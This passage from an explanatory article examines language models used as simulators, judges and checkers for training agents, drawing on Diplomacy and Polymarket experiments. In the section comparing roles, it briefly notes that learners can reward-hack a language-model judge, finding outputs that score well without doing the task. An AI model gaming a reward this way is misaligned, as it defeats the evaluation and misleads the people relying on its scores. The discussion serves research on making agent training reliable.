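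Exact match is a harsh test here because the models had to predict a single board, and even a perfect simulator can't predict with certainty what a person will decide.

The gap was smaller in Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. Models predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over an hour. GPT-6 Sol was right 54.6% of the time when it saw every trader's orders and 48.5% when it saw only the agent's. Qwen3-8B scored 65.5% and 60.2%. LightGBM, a conventional statistical method, did slightly better than both. Ni and colleagues think the other traders' orders mattered less because the agent's own large order often moved the price.

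#### Plans that work only in simulation

Ni and colleagues then tested plans for Diplomacy. DipNet acted as the agent for ten phases in each simulator. The rules engine then replayed its orders against opponents who responded to the real board. A game counted as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centers as it started with. When DipNet played directly in the engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of games.

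| Simulator | Orders it received | Success in simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | All players' | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent's only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | All players' | 55.6% | 50.6% |

When GPT-6 Sol had to imagine the opponents, more than half of the plans that succeeded in simulation failed in the real game. When it was given every player's orders, it was if anything too pessimistic, with 41.0% success compared with 65.0% for direct play. The optimism therefore seems to come from the imagined opponents, who may have resisted too little.

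A replay is a severe test because the agent can't react when the board turns out differently. A policy that trained in the simulator but was given the real board each turn might do better than 39.8%. DipNet played the same way in both settings, so it wasn't exploiting the simulator. A policy trained to maximize simulated success could produce a larger gap.

The selection problem can be seen directly when an agent chooses among several actions. DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders at each movement phase, and the agent took the set with the best predicted result. When the simulator had the opponents' orders, more candidates led to better results, and the best simulator nearly matched the rules engine. Without those orders, the agent gained almost nothing. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted gain kept growing but the real gain did not.

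To judge an alternative action, a simulator also has to separate that action's effect from everything else that might happen. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders and looked at cases where the change did not affect the next board. When Qwen3-8B was given only the agent's orders, it predicted a different board in 59.6% of these cases. When it was also given the other players' orders, this fell to 29.4%.

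GPT-6 Sol got worse with the extra information, going from 40.4% to 83.3%, and this may be partly because its predictions were inconsistent. It predicted the same changes every time in only three of 17 sets of identical prompts. This random variation makes some candidates look better than others by chance.

#### Errors over several steps

Over longer rollouts, accuracy fell much faster when the other players' orders were missing. This is clearer in *F1*, which gives partial credit for each unit in the right place, than in exact match. On the fifth board of a rollout, GPT-6 Sol scored 83.4% with all the orders and 53.9% with only the agent's. When it instead received the true board before each prediction, those scores rose to 96.4% and 86.6%, because it was no longer building on its own mistakes.

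#### Learning from imagined games

Despite these failures, simulated games were useful for training. DipNet played games in the rules engine and in a simulator that received only the agent's orders. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, then learned to imitate the agent's orders in the successful games and played 200 test games in the engine.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real games | 47.5% |
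| 1,000 simulated games | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated games | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real games | 54.0% |
| 2,000 simulated games | 47.5% |
| 1,000 real games, starting from the weights of a simulator | 59.5% |

Adding 1,000 simulated games to 1,000 real ones helped almost as much as adding 1,000 more real games. Training on simulated games alone helped less. With 200 test games, differences of a few points could be chance, but the average change in supply centers also favored real games. It was 0.25 centers better for the policy trained on 2,000 real games than for the one trained on 2,000 simulated games, a difference of about twice the standard error.

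The simulator produced useful lessons even though its plans fail half the time, probably because the learner copied DipNet's orders, which were sensible responses to the boards DipNet saw, even if those boards were imaginary. The simulator overestimated success, but this affected only which games counted as successes, and it accepted 72.5% of its own games, not much more than the 62.9% that succeeded in the engine. If the learner had instead trained to maximize simulated success, the false outcomes would have affected every decision.

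The best result, 59.5%, came from a policy that started from the weights of a simulator trained on 320,000 transitions from human games, so it benefited from far more real data than the other policies. A policy that started from a simulator trained on 20,000 transitions reached 55.0%. Neither result has a control for the effect of extra training on Diplomacy text.

### Comparing the roles

A language model can take two further roles in a learning loop. As an *outcome judge*, it scores outcomes that the real environment has produced, which is how Klissarov and colleagues trained their Wordle and NetHack agents. As a *checker*, it approves or rejects an action that another model has proposed, as in the WebShop test. The roles differ in the consequences of an error and in who or what can detect it.

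| Role | What an error does | How it can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A bad action takes effect in the real environment | The environment shows the outcome |
| Simulator | A false outcome enters the training data | Somebody compares it with the real environment or exact rules |
| Outcome judge | The learner gets the wrong reward for a true outcome | A person or program scores the same outcome again |
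| Checker, wrongly approving | A bad action goes ahead, as it would have without a checker | The environment shows the outcome |
| Checker, wrongly rejecting | The learner misses a good action | Somebody tries a sample of rejected actions |

The policy role is the best choice for avoiding falsehoods if mistakes do little harm, as in a game or a disposable copy of a database, because the learner gets accurate feedback on its actions. It is the most dangerous role if actions can cause serious or irreversible harm, because the feedback arrives after the harm.

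An outcome judge scores the true outcome instead of generating a state, so its errors are easier to find than a simulator's. The outcome remains on record, and people can score it again. But a learner can exploit a judge as well as a simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes that scoring by a language model is prone to reward hacking, in which the learner finds outputs that score well without doing the task well. A judge also can't prevent harm, since it scores an action's outcome only after the action.

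A checker can do the least damage. If it wrongly approves an action, the result is no worse than without a check, unless the developers relied on the check and gave the agent more freedom. Wrong rejections are harder to notice. The agent never takes the rejected action, so nobody sees that it would have worked, and a learner trained on the remaining actions will learn to avoid good ones.

A simulator that generates whole training runs needs the strongest evidence of accuracy, since its errors can accumulate over many steps and training can steer the learner toward them. The survey still describes successes, including Simia-RL, a system in which a language model simulates office software. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained on the real software, and the survey suggests this was because the simulated environment gave more consistent feedback.

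Simulated people are a greater concern. The survey reports that many simulated users were too polite and forgiving in a comparison of 31 language-model simulators with 451 real participants. An agent trained with them could learn that customers rarely complain.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The evidence most clearly supports final tests in the real environment, because they revealed most of the failures described here, including the Diplomacy plans that worked only in simulation. The test has to cover the trained policy, because a simulator's accuracy before training is weak evidence of its accuracy in the states the policy will later visit. If real actions are dangerous, the test has to use a faithful copy of the system instead.

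Mixing in real data also helps. In WebShop, Li and colleagues started GPT-4o's rollouts with real search results. The consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100% because the simulator no longer had to invent products it couldn't know about. The Diplomacy results suggest that real games are also worth adding to simulated ones, though no experiment there compared mixed and purely real data beyond 2,000 games.

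The case for short rollouts is good but less direct. The simulation lemma and the five-step Diplomacy test both show errors growing with rollout length, and the survey describes a simulator for computer tasks that stopped being useful after about three steps, even with tutorials to consult. None of these studies trained policies on rollouts of different lengths to compare them. An alternative can be to predict further ahead in a single step. In Polymarket, the fine-tuned models were more accurate when they forecast the price 24 hours ahead directly than when they chained 24 hourly predictions. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, was right 64.4% of the time with one forecast and 60.2% with the chain. GPT-6 Luna, a prompted model, was more accurate with the chain, partly because it predicted "no change" far too often when forecasting directly.

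Executable rules remove a class of errors. If a language model writes the rules as a program, or a database stores the state, the same action always has the same effect, and people can inspect and test the simulator. When Ni and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol guess the other players' orders and used the rules engine to work out the result, the share of correct boards rose from 11.9% to 17.1%. The fine-tuned models gained almost nothing from the engine, because they already applied the rules fairly well and their main problem was guessing the orders. Written rules can be wrong, as GPT-4's first planning rules were, but a person can find the error and correct it permanently.

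A program can simulate only the parts of a system that follow rules. For a customer-service agent, it can compute how a refund changes the database, but it can't predict how the customer will react. Ni and colleagues recommend planning for a range of possible reactions instead of a single predicted one. They did not test this, although it addresses the most damaging failure in their experiments.
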